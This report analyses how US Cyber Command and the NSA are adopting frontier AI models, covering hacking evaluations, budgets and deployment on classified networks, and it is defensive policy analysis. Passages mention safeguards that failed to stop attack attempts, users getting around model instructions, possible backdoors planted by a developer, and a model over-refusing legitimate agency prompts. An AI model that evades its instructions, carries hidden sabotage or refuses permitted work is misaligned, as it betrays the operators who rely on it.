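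In June, Anthropic released a limited public version of Mythos called Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities but blocks hacking requests or passes them to a weaker model, according to SC Media. A later model, Mythos 5.1, had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any Anthropic model released by then. From October, security professionals could apply to use it with fewer restrictions. Both companies have since released newer versions, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores may understate what the best models could do by December.

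Companies can restrict models like these because they keep the weights private. They lose that control when they release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

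Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. But it built no top-level exploits in ExploitBench, where the leading models averaged 20 out of 41 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

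| Results published in 2026 | Model | Times it finished "The Last Ones" in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 |
| July | Best publicly released closed model | 7 |

If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, one as capable as the original Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos was an unusually large jump that open-weight developers might take longer to match. Anthropic's estimate was too long for its closest competitor, but in early December, eight months after Mythos Preview, it could still be about right for models that anyone can use without restrictions.

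## What AI work had Cyber Command and the NSA done before?

By May 2026, Cyber Command already had a five-year AI plan, a task force to carry it out and a general in charge of AI. The NSA had a center for AI security and had let thousands of its analysts try generative AI. Some of this work overlapped with the May task force's job.

### The AI roadmap

In the defense policy act for fiscal 2023, Congress told Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer to write a five-year guide to adopting AI quickly for cyber operations, including the data the systems would need. They had to coordinate with several other officials, including the director of the NSA, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*. The director of the NSA also commands Cyber Command.

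The result, which the command calls its AI roadmap, has three aims. Rudd listed them for senators on 28 April, about a week before his email. Cyber Command wants to use AI in all of its missions, counter the threats that AI creates, and make AI easier to adopt, partly by writing policies and ethical standards.

These aims are broad, but U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024) gives an idea of their scale. The roadmap contained more than 100 activities, and the command planned to start with over 60 pilot projects and 26 other initiatives. Its deputy director of plans said the roadmap would bring AI into "all aspects of our operations". Politico described the May task force's job in nearly the same words, so its breadth was not new and may just reflect how the command talks about AI.

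### The 2024 AI task force

General Timothy Haugh, who then led both organizations, set up the earlier AI task force in April 2024. He put it in the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of the command that hunts foreign hackers, and told it to carry out the roadmap. Until then, the command had used AI wherever someone saw an opportunity. GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats* quotes Haugh as wanting "a systemic approach" instead.

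Finding security flaws was one purpose of Cyber Command's AI work from the beginning. In 2024, two years before Anthropic announced Mythos, CDO Magazine quoted Haugh as saying that the command was working to use AI to identify and close vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's networks. The command's budget request for fiscal 2026, which also predates Mythos, listed "vulnerabilities and exploits" among five categories of AI use. Mythos may later have made this work urgent for Rudd.

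The task force works mainly through short trials, each lasting 90 days under the fiscal 2026 budget plan. That is long enough to try a tool on a real problem and drop it if it fails. DefenseScoop reports that the trials were to cover threat detection, automated data analysis and decision-making. The command also planned to build infrastructure for using commercial AI and to have outside parties assess new tools at its Cyber Immersion Laboratory.

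It is hard to tell how well this has worked. Rudd told the senators that the number of pilot projects was growing and that many were "having operational impacts today". He didn't name any of them or say how many had failed. A commander's annual statement to Congress is partly a case for his budget, so the claim deserves some skepticism. The statement does show that the 2024 AI task force was still active when Rudd created the new one.

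### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA's best-known AI group works on a different problem, protecting AI systems. General Nakasone announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, after an NSA study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports that he placed it inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which helps private companies that supply the military defend themselves against foreign hackers.

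The NSA's AI Security Center combined work the agency had been doing in several places. Joseph Clark writes in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* that the center develops advice on good practice, methods for evaluating AI systems and frameworks for judging their risks. Haugh said in 2024 that it could help most by protecting AI companies' intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly. A frontier model's most valuable intellectual property is probably its weights.

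On 20 May 2026, the day Politico reported on the task force, the center published security advice on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software and data (NSA, 2026). Agents often depend on such connections. The advice was public and for anyone building these systems, but the same design questions would come up on a top-secret network.

The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 now requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts* reports that the executive order President Trump postponed in May would have made the NSA responsible for classified evaluations of frontier models.

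This explains why Rudd would want the center's experts on the task force. They specialize in assessing whether AI systems are secure, which is most of what he asked the task force to study. But the center's public work is mostly advice to others, and there is little public evidence that it has run a frontier model on an isolated network itself.

Rudd's reorganization of the NSA in September left the future of the center's parent organization, the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, unclear, according to Matishak.

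### Generative AI at the NSA

In 2024 Haugh said the NSA had more than 170 generative AI projects, though a large share were meant to help staff learn. Over the previous year, the agency had tried out generative AI with more than 7,000 analysts, who were learning to use it for intelligence, cybersecurity and office work.

Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report, puts the NSA's staff at more than 30,000. If the figure was similar in 2024, nearly a quarter of the agency took part. Haugh gave the number of projects and participants, but he didn't say how often the analysts used the tools, whether they did their jobs any better, which models they had, or which networks they used them on. An analyst who summarized public news reports on an unclassified computer would count the same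 as one who searched intercepted messages on a classified network.

The agency still seemed to be working out what to do with AI two years later. In June 2026 The Record described it as "grappling" with how best to use AI in its operations. In September its cybersecurity chief was still talking about the future, saying that AI would make tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Neither report means that the 2024 trial failed, because models improved so much in those two years that the agency would have had to rethink its plans anyway.

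### The chief AI officers

Cyber Command created the position of chief AI officer in 2025, and Brigadier General Reid Novotny became the first to hold it that November. He announced his appointment on LinkedIn, MeriTalk reported. The position gave AI a senior advocate in the command's headquarters. The 2024 AI task force had less reach there because it was part of a subordinate force.

Rudd told senators that a general in the headquarters, evidently Novotny, was leading the effort to "explore and apply" AI to cyber missions and was working with the 2024 task force. Novotny was also planning how the command would switch between models and how closely people would supervise them. He would have been an obvious choice to run the May task force, since Rudd wanted a Cyber Command officer in charge, but none of the accounts of the email names him.

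He left the post after about ten months. His successor, Ronzelle Green, is a rear admiral in the Coast Guard Reserve with a doctorate in systems engineering. Green led research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and was chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, according to The Record. He also worked on bringing America's closest intelligence partners into the Pentagon's intelligence work. He has therefore spent much of his career around classified systems, which should help if he has to put AI models on them. But he arrived four months after Rudd's email and inherited pilot projects scattered across the command.

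### The money

Cyber Command asked for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and nearly 28 times as much, $138 million, in fiscal 2027, which began in October. The request rose from about 0.1% to about 3.5% of the nearly $4 billion that Rudd said the command controls.

Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) quotes the budget documents on what the $138 million would pay for.

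| Area | What the command wants to buy or build |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and reconnaissance | Faster processing of large sets of data; better tracking of adversaries |
| Attack | Help with choosing targets and planning missions; automation of manual work |
| Defense | Faster analysis of malicious software, including on missions abroad; standard reports |
| Shared foundations | Generative models and agents for operations; model training; checks on AI systems; staff training |

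Two other items in the request relate directly to the May task force. The command wanted to provide large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, "at multiple classifications", and to copy AI task forces across the command so that successful trials could become normal practice. The Pentagon takes months to prepare a budget, so the command had almost certainly made both plans before Rudd sent his email.

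The change was less sudden than the jump from $5 million suggests. The command ran AI projects before it had a budget line for them, and it created the line by moving money out of its operations and maintenance budget. The comparison also leaves out a much larger sum, the $250 million that Congress provided in July 2025. According to the text of the law reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025), the money is for "the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort". MeriTalk's *Reconciliation package pours billions into AI cyber programs* lists the same amount. The law gives the money to the Secretary of Defense, who can use it until the end of September 2029.

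If the Pentagon spends the $250 million evenly over fiscal 2026 to 2029, and the $138 million comes on top of it, the command's AI work would get about $68 million in fiscal 2026 and $200 million in fiscal 2027. Funding would roughly triple, a much smaller increase than the budget line alone shows. The actual schedule may be quite different, and other parts of the budget probably include some AI spending.

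Rudd was most likely referring to the $250 million when he thanked Congress for "a significant and strategic investment" in the command's AI. The amounts in the budget line were only requests, which Congress can raise or cut. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) shows that the year's defense appropriations were approved on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year. Temporary funding laws usually stop the Pentagon from starting new projects, so the command probably couldn't spend its $5 million until about three months before the task force began in May.

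The command expects the budget line to shrink again, to $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. The line covers only research and development, so the command may plan to build the infrastructure first and then pay the running costs from other accounts. Forecasts that far ahead are also often little more than placeholders. The fiscal 2026 defense policy act requires the annual review of the command's budget powers to check whether its AI spending matches the roadmap's milestones.

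### What the May task force adds

Rudd probably did not intend the May task force to replace the 2024 one. He had just told the Senate that the pilot projects were succeeding, and his command was asking for money to create more groups of the same kind.

A more serious possibility is that the new task force duplicates existing work. The 2024 AI task force was already testing new tools, and part of the fiscal 2026 money was for using commercial AI. The chief AI officer was exploring uses for AI across the command, and the AI Security Center was writing methods for evaluating AI on national security systems, which include top-secret networks. The fiscal 2026 defense policy act also requires the Pentagon to form a department-wide team to set standards for testing and securing AI models.

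The NSA and Cyber Command had also worked together on AI before. In 2024 Haugh said the two were learning about AI together and would look at sharing computers. Rudd seems to have added a single group with staff from both, in which the NSA's security experts work under a Cyber Command officer on the most capable commercial models. The earlier groups had somewhat different jobs.

Rudd has not publicly explained why he wanted a new group, but the way the two organizations work suggests a good practical reason. A 90-day trial can show whether a tool saves an analyst time, but it is less suited to deciding whether a frontier model is safe on a network full of the NSA's secrets. The 2024 AI task force was part of Cyber Command, so it could not make that decision for the NSA. Rudd can decide for both organizations, within Pentagon and intelligence rules, and a joint group could give him one answer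 to act on.

He could also have given the job to Novotny and the AI Security Center instead of creating a task force. A task force may have been quicker, but it added another group to a command that already had trouble keeping track of its AI projects. The Army's cyber headquarters, for example, has had its own AI effort since spring 2023, according to *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025). MeriTalk reported that the headquarters' Task Force Lexington began a few weeks before Rudd's email and by October was working out how agents could fill every role on a network defense team. The Army does not seem to have waited for the May task force's findings, though it may not have needed them for work outside top-secret networks.

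## How does a commercial AI model get onto a top-secret network?

A top-secret network has no connection to the data centers that run ChatGPT and Claude, so a commercial model has to run on computers inside the network. The Pentagon has done this on classified networks with Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security users.

Most of the public detail about Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over being designated a supply-chain risk. The evidence doesn't show whether Claude Gov ran on Top Secret networks, but the steps would be much the same there.

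### What "access" can mean

The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* lists three things he could have meant: a service that the company controls, a version inside a government environment, or access for security testing. A government environment can be a cloud company's classified data center or an agency's own machines. The table shows who usually controls what, though a contract can change this.

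| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can update the model or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run service | The developer or its cloud provider | The agency, and the company unless the design or contract prevents it | The company |
| Copy in a classified cloud region | The cloud company, on computers reserved for the government | The agency, and possibly the cloud company's cleared staff | The cloud company and the agency |
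| Copy on government machines | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Access for testing only | Usually the developer | The testers, and possibly the developer | Usually the developer |

Anthropic gives up nearly all control of Claude Gov when it supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. It can't then read the prompts, change the model or shut it down, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This account comes largely from an Anthropic executive, but the government offered no evidence against it. The Pentagon had earlier argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but dropped that argument as the case went on.

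OpenAI kept a larger role. It says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models will run only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" that it operates. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can update, which are programs that check how people are using the model. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers also help the government use the system, but the company doesn't say whether they can read prompts. In March the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. At that point, half of the organizations in the May task force would have needed a new agreement to use those services.

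It is less clear how the NSA gets Mythos. Defense One reports that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls. Anthropic could not have switched off an isolated copy like Claude Gov, although officials could have told staff to stop using it. The NSA therefore probably got at least some of its access through a service that Anthropic or a partner controlled. If that service ran outside top-secret networks, analysts would have had to keep top-secret material out of their prompts.

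Testing gives an agency much less than the other arrangements do. Under President Trump's June executive order, developers can volunteer to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The NSA would learn what the model could do, but its analysts would not get a tool for their daily work.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the directive that followed the order, favors arrangements the government controls. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An isolated copy largely meets this requirement by design, but an agency using a company-run service has to rely on the contract.

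### Security authorization

Before a system can run on a Pentagon network, a senior official has to sign an "authorization to operate", accepting the security risk on the department's behalf. The official needs to know who supplied the system, where it runs and how it behaves, each of which requires separate checks.

Vetting the company can take the longest. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for cloud systems at impact levels 4 and 5, but Claude needed further approval for anything secret.

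A developer can save time by using a cloud company whose classified data centers the government has already approved. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Oracle, one of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements, says its government cloud includes Top Secret regions and regions for special access programs, which further restrict who may enter (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Adding a model to one of these regions should take much less work than approving a new building, network and staff.

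The model itself still needs testing. For each new version of Claude, the cloud provider and the Pentagon ran their own evaluations. They gave the model prompts resembling real work, then compared its answers with people's answers and baseline results. Anthropic responded to the Pentagon's feedback but did not run or supervise the tests.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants this process to go faster. Under his January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), officials are to accept one another's authorizations more readily, and a new monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy states that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment", the possibility that a model might not do quite what its users intend.

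That is easier to accept for a chatbot that drafts travel forms than for one that searches the NSA's files. Hegseth's board may also lack power over intelligence rules set outside the Pentagon. The presidential memorandum requires the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to propose standard tests for AI in national security by early October. Standard tests could save time if agencies trust each other's results, and the assignment overlaps with what Rudd asked the task force to study.

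### Moving the files across

A model arrives as very large files containing the weights, along with the software that runs them. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon appears to have described how they moved a particular model onto a classified network. Usually, authorized staff either copy the files to a removable drive and carry it inside, or send them through a "data diode", a device that physically allows data to travel only into the classified network.

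Staff need to confirm that the files are the ones the developer sent. They can compare a cryptographic hash of each file with the one the developer published or supplied separately, since changing even one number in the weights would change the hash. They also scan for malicious software. Some older model file formats can run hidden code when a program opens them, so a format that stores only numbers is safer. None of these checks can show whether the developer, or someone who broke into its systems, trained the model to misbehave.

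Copying a model's files doesn't take long. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, is roughly 670 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about an hour and a half. If a model takes months to reach a top-secret network, the delay almost certainly comes from approvals, testing or a shortage of computers.

### Memory, chips and power

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret, but DeepSeek-R1 gives a rough idea of the hardware a large model needs. It has 671 billion parameters, or numerical weights. The minimum memory it needs is that number times the storage each parameter takes. Storing the parameters less precisely saves memory but can make the answers worse.

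| Precision | Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | Nvidia H200 chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 bytes | 1,342 gigabytes | 10 |
| 8-bit | 1 byte | 671 gigabytes | 5 |
| 4-bit | Half a byte | 336 gigabytes | 3 |

Each H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek published R1 mostly in 8-bit form, so a standard server with eight of these chips can hold it with about 450 gigabytes left. The server needs much of that space to keep track of users' conversations, especially if they paste in long documents. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters at a time, but the selection keeps changing, so the server has to keep all of R1's parameters in memory.

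Cyber Command or the NSA could easily afford one server. It might support a small team, but thousands of analysts would need many copies of the model. Agents use even more computing power because they can work for hours on a single request. A closed frontier model could also be several times larger than R1.

A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a one-megawatt site could run fewer than 100 of them after allowing for cooling. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes plans for sites of that size and larger. The smallest would be portable data centers of up to one megawatt that can work without an outside connection. Regional centers would have at least 10 megawatts, and national ones at least 100. The national centers would train very large models on classified data, which takes far more computing power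 than running a model a company has already trained.

The hardware also has to be in a building with guards, controlled entry, protection against electronic eavesdropping and technicians with security clearances. When demand rises, a commercial cloud company can move work to spare chips in another city, but work in a top-secret region can only move to sites approved for the same information. Drives that have held top-secret data normally can't return to ordinary use, so it is hard to borrow equipment for a busy month.

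Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon would no longer wait three to five years for new infrastructure. It plans to build on federal land while using companies' existing computing capacity. That capacity should help with unclassified work almost immediately, but it will help with top-secret work only if it is in approved facilities or the companies can convert it. In June the president ordered a plan, due by early September, for AI computing centers with "high security requirements", which suggests that the government did not think it had enough of them.

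### Connecting the model to secret data

A commercial model is trained on public and licensed material, so it contains almost no secret information. It can't answer a question about last night's intercepted messages unless someone gives it the messages. An analyst can paste them in, but the model is far more useful if it can search the agency's files.

The usual method is called retrieval. When an analyst asks a question, a separate program searches the files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers using that text. The search program has to check the analyst's permissions before it fetches anything, so two NSA analysts in different compartments could correctly get different answers to the same question from the same model.

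A model should have access only to information its user is allowed to see. Models don't follow instructions reliably enough to be trusted to withhold the rest, and a determined user can often get around those instructions. Likewise, an agent working for an analyst should be able to open only the files she can open, even if wider access would let it finish faster.

An agency can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the agency's own documents, to teach it the vocabulary of a particular foreign military, for example. But the model may then repeat parts of those documents to anyone who uses it, and a single secret is hard to remove from the weights. The safest rule would be to limit the model to people allowed to see all of its training material. Stanley's plan includes training on classified data from across the government and fine-tuning on regional data, such as local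 dialects in intercepted communications. He doesn't explain how the Pentagon would keep users from seeing secrets they don't need to know. On the NSA's networks, where compartments are common, retrieval looks like the better starting point.

Logs let the agency check afterward who asked what, which files the search program fetched and what an agent did with them. The logs will contain secrets, so the people who review them need the right clearances and compartment access. Claude Gov had a limited monitoring system that gave each prompt a risk score, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the system could not block anything. The government would have had to look for misuse or strange behavior itself.

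This isolation also makes ordinary faults harder to fix. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve it. On a top-secret network, an agency might have to reproduce a fault with unclassified text before it could show the company what went wrong.

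### Updates and delay

To update an installed copy of Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test and then install in place of the old one. The old model doesn't change in the meantime, so its test results stay valid, but its weaknesses also remain.

Delays matter more because models improve quickly. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that reached the top-secret network six months late could handle tasks only about 40% as long as the newest model could.

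The best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in July, so after such a delay the NSA's newest model might be no better at hacking than one that any foreign intelligence service could download. Many jobs don't need the latest model, and an analyst who wants a long report summarized may hardly notice the difference. The delay matters more for finding vulnerabilities, because a weaker model may miss them altogether.

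Hegseth's strategy directs the Pentagon's AI office to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release. It doesn't limit this goal to unclassified networks, and it makes a company's ability to meet the deadline a main criterion for future purchases. The schedule leaves little time for careful testing. If a new version behaves differently with an agency's search tools or agents, staff may discover this only after they start relying on it.

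An unnamed Pentagon official has claimed much faster results. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The article doesn't name the network. It could have been classified or unclassified, since the Pentagon uses Gemini on its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, and Google also has an agreement for classified work.

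GenAI.mil is the more likely of the two, because Gemini had been running there since December 2025 and the portal needs less security. "Integrated" is also ambiguous, since engineers can connect a model to a system before anyone has permission to use it for real work. The official was answering criticism that the Pentagon was slow, and probably chose a favorable example. The claim shows that some updates can be quick but is poor evidence about top-secret networks.

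### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is separate from the classified projects, though it uses some of the same companies' models. It is a website for the Pentagon's more than three million personnel, who log in with their department identity cards. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025). By the end of August 2026 it had attracted more than 1.7 million users.

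The portal runs at impact level 5, so staff can't use it for anything secret. They mostly use it to work with documents. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) describes nine people in an Army headquarters who used it to write a complete set of orders for an exercise in six weeks. The Pentagon told Congress that this normally took a much larger staff six to nine months, but did not say how good the orders were.

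Even at this level, adding a new company's model took a long time. The Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT would join the portal. In June, OpenAI expected it to debut in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026), but it arrived on 31 August, nearly two months late. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes part of the wait to months of security testing. Military Times cites a former defense official as saying that such testing involves both DISA and the NSA.

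The figures of nearly seven months for ChatGPT and four days for Gemini may both be accurate, but they may measure different things. OpenAI had to get its whole service approved, while Google may only have had to replace one model in a service the Pentagon already trusted. If top-secret networks work the same way, each company's first model will arrive slowly, and later ones could arrive much faster.

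Hegseth's strategy calls for GenAI.mil to reach "all classification levels", so the portal might eventually offer models on classified networks too. In August it was still unclassified, and the Pentagon was developing AI for classified networks and combat separately. The number of people using GenAI.mil is therefore a poor measure of progress toward putting commercial AI on top-secret networks.

### Cyber Command's plan to swap models

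Cyber Command plans to let operators switch between models, which would keep it from depending on any one company. Novotny told Axios that besides Chinese models, operators might want "something very boutique", which could mean a small model for one specialized job.

He didn't describe the design, but engineers usually do this by putting a common gateway between the users' software and the models. An analyst's program sends a request to the gateway, which checks her permissions, records the request and passes it to a model. When a better model arrives, staff install it and change a setting in the gateway. The analyst's program and most of the security controls around it can stay the same.

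The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic shows why the command would want a gateway. In March the Pentagon ordered its organizations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By August, officials said they had replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that had used it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A gateway might have shortened that work from months to days wherever another approved model was already installed. A gateway also lets the command compare models on the same task and puts pressure on companies to offer better terms.

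Swapping models has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Every model on the list needs its own tests and approval, and a spare kept ready to take over at once occupies expensive chips even when idle. Models also respond differently to the same instructions. One may refuse a request that another accepts, or use a search tool differently, so staff would have to retest important tasks after each change. A gateway also can't do much about AI built into other products. Some defense contractors had built Claude into the software they sold to the government, and replacing it there means changing the product.

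An open-weight Chinese model is technically one of the easier models to install, because Cyber Command would not need the developer's help. Operators might want to study a model that foreign hackers are using, or to use one that is good at a particular language or task.

But isolation doesn't make the model trustworthy. Its developer could have trained it to give subtly bad answers about certain subjects, or to write software with hidden flaws, and tests might not reveal this. It would be safer to study the model on separate machines that hold no secrets. Nobody has said publicly that Cyber Command runs a Chinese model on a top-secret network, and the command would need permission to run one even if the infrastructure were ready.

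The command has not said whether Novotny's successor will keep the plan, but the wider Pentagon is moving in the same direction. Hegseth's strategy requires AI systems to have replaceable parts, with enough documentation for another company to connect its product without the original contractor's help. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a department official repeated the aim of avoiding dependence on one supplier when ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil. The task force could build on this work, but it would still have to decide which models are safe enough to put behind the gateway and which files each may search.

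## What would the models be used for, and under what rules?

The only use of a frontier model at the NSA that journalists have described in any detail is finding security flaws in American military systems and foreign networks. Officials have mentioned other uses, but mostly as plans or as trials whose results they have not published. The rules come mainly from laws and policies that predate these models and apply to cyber operations with or without AI. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber tools.

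In this table, "documented" means officials have described the use on the record, "reported" means unnamed people described it to journalists, and "proposed" means it appears only in plans or budget requests.

| Use | Status | What the public doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in the military's own systems | Reported, with Mythos | How many flaws the NSA has found or fixed |
| Sorting alarms | Proposed at Cyber Command | Whether any trial has worked |
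| Reading intercepted data | Partly documented | Whether the NSA's trials included intercepts |
| Planning operations | Proposed | Which decisions a model would influence |
| Finding ways into foreign networks | Reported, with Mythos | Whether the NSA has used it in a real operation |

### The NSA and Mythos

On 19 April, 12 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model. One source said the agency was among the organizations that had access but that Anthropic had not publicly named. The NSA did not respond to questions.

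Senator Elissa Slotkin asked General Rudd about it nine days later. He did not want to "speak to one specific model", according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026). When she pressed him, he said his organizations were looking at all sufficiently powerful models. Slotkin said she would take that as a yes and changed the subject before he could reply, so the exchange is weak evidence that the NSA had the model.

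In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations". TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarizes the story. Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its staff and adapt the model to specific tasks. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. But it was unclear whether the NSA was using the model in live operations, or whether the engineers were helping with any. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* repeats the claim without independent confirmation.

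The New York Times gave the fullest account in August, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials said the Pentagon, despite banning Anthropic's products, was letting the NSA use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using the model to test the defenses of the US military's networks. It was also looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and measuring whether Mythos could break into highly protected ones. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". But the Pentagon was not letting anyone use Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code.

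The officials were anonymous, and some probably wanted to show that the ban was a mistake, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how useful Mythos was. But three news organizations reported that the NSA had the model, and the agency has not denied it, so that claim is very likely true.

It is less certain what the NSA does with foreign networks. Defense One described the same work more cautiously, as evaluating the model's ability to identify weaknesses in those countries' networks. The agency could do that without accessing a foreign computer, for example by buying the kind of router a foreign ministry uses and having Mythos search its software in a laboratory. Probing the ministry's own router would be an intelligence operation and would need the corresponding approvals. The word "experimental" fits laboratory work better, but neither article makes clear which kind the NSA is doing.

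If the tests go well, the NSA's hacking division would probably be the main user. In July the agency restored the division's old name, Tailored Access Operations. Deputy director Tim Kosiba, who once worked in the division, led the change, according to *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026). A former employee complained that an earlier reorganization had separated the people who write hacking tools from the people who use them.

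A model like Mythos could do some of the toolmakers' work. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to write, while researchers had already used older models to produce some in hours. With such a model, an operator who finds unexpected software on a target could get a new tool the same day.

### Defending the military's networks

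A model searching the military's own systems can find two kinds of problem. One is a mistake in how staff set up a system, such as an old account that still has administrator rights. The Pentagon can correct that itself within minutes. The other is a flaw in software from a company such as Microsoft or Cisco. The Pentagon usually has to tell the company about the flaw and wait for it to write a fix.

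Sorting alarms is a more routine job, and a security team might want help with it because even a detector that seems very accurate can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a network records 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 100 of them are part of an attack. A detector flags 99% of the hostile events, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000 a day. Analysts then receive roughly 1,099 alarms, of which 99, or about 9%, are real.

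Now suppose an AI model reviews the alarms first. It throws out 90% of the false ones and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones.

| | Detector alone | Detector and model |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 99 | 94 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 48% |
| Hostile events nobody will look at | 1 | 6 |
| Analysts' time, at 10 minutes per alarm | 183 hours | 32 hours |

The model cuts the analysts' work by more than 80%, but it discards five attacks that the detector caught. Whether it helps depends on how many analysts there are. A team with 60 analyst-hours a day could check only 360 of the original alarms and, picking at random, would find about 32 attacks. With the model, it could check all the remaining alarms and find 94. A team large enough to check every original alarm would do slightly better without the model, finding 99.

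The five discarded attacks could also be unusually dangerous. A skilled foreign spy tries to look like an ordinary employee, so a model that discards ordinary-looking activity may miss the spy. It would be safer to have the model rank the alarms by urgency without deleting any. Analysts could then work down the list and check a random sample from the bottom to find the model's mistakes.

Cyber Command planned trials of AI for threat detection in its fiscal 2026 budget, but it has not published any error rates. Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy*, told a House committee in April that AI would automate "lower risk areas" of cyber work so that people could focus on specialized skills. Sorting alarms would seem to be lower risk, since a model that only sorts can't break anything, but this holds only if analysts still find the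 attacks that the model misjudges.

### Intelligence and planning

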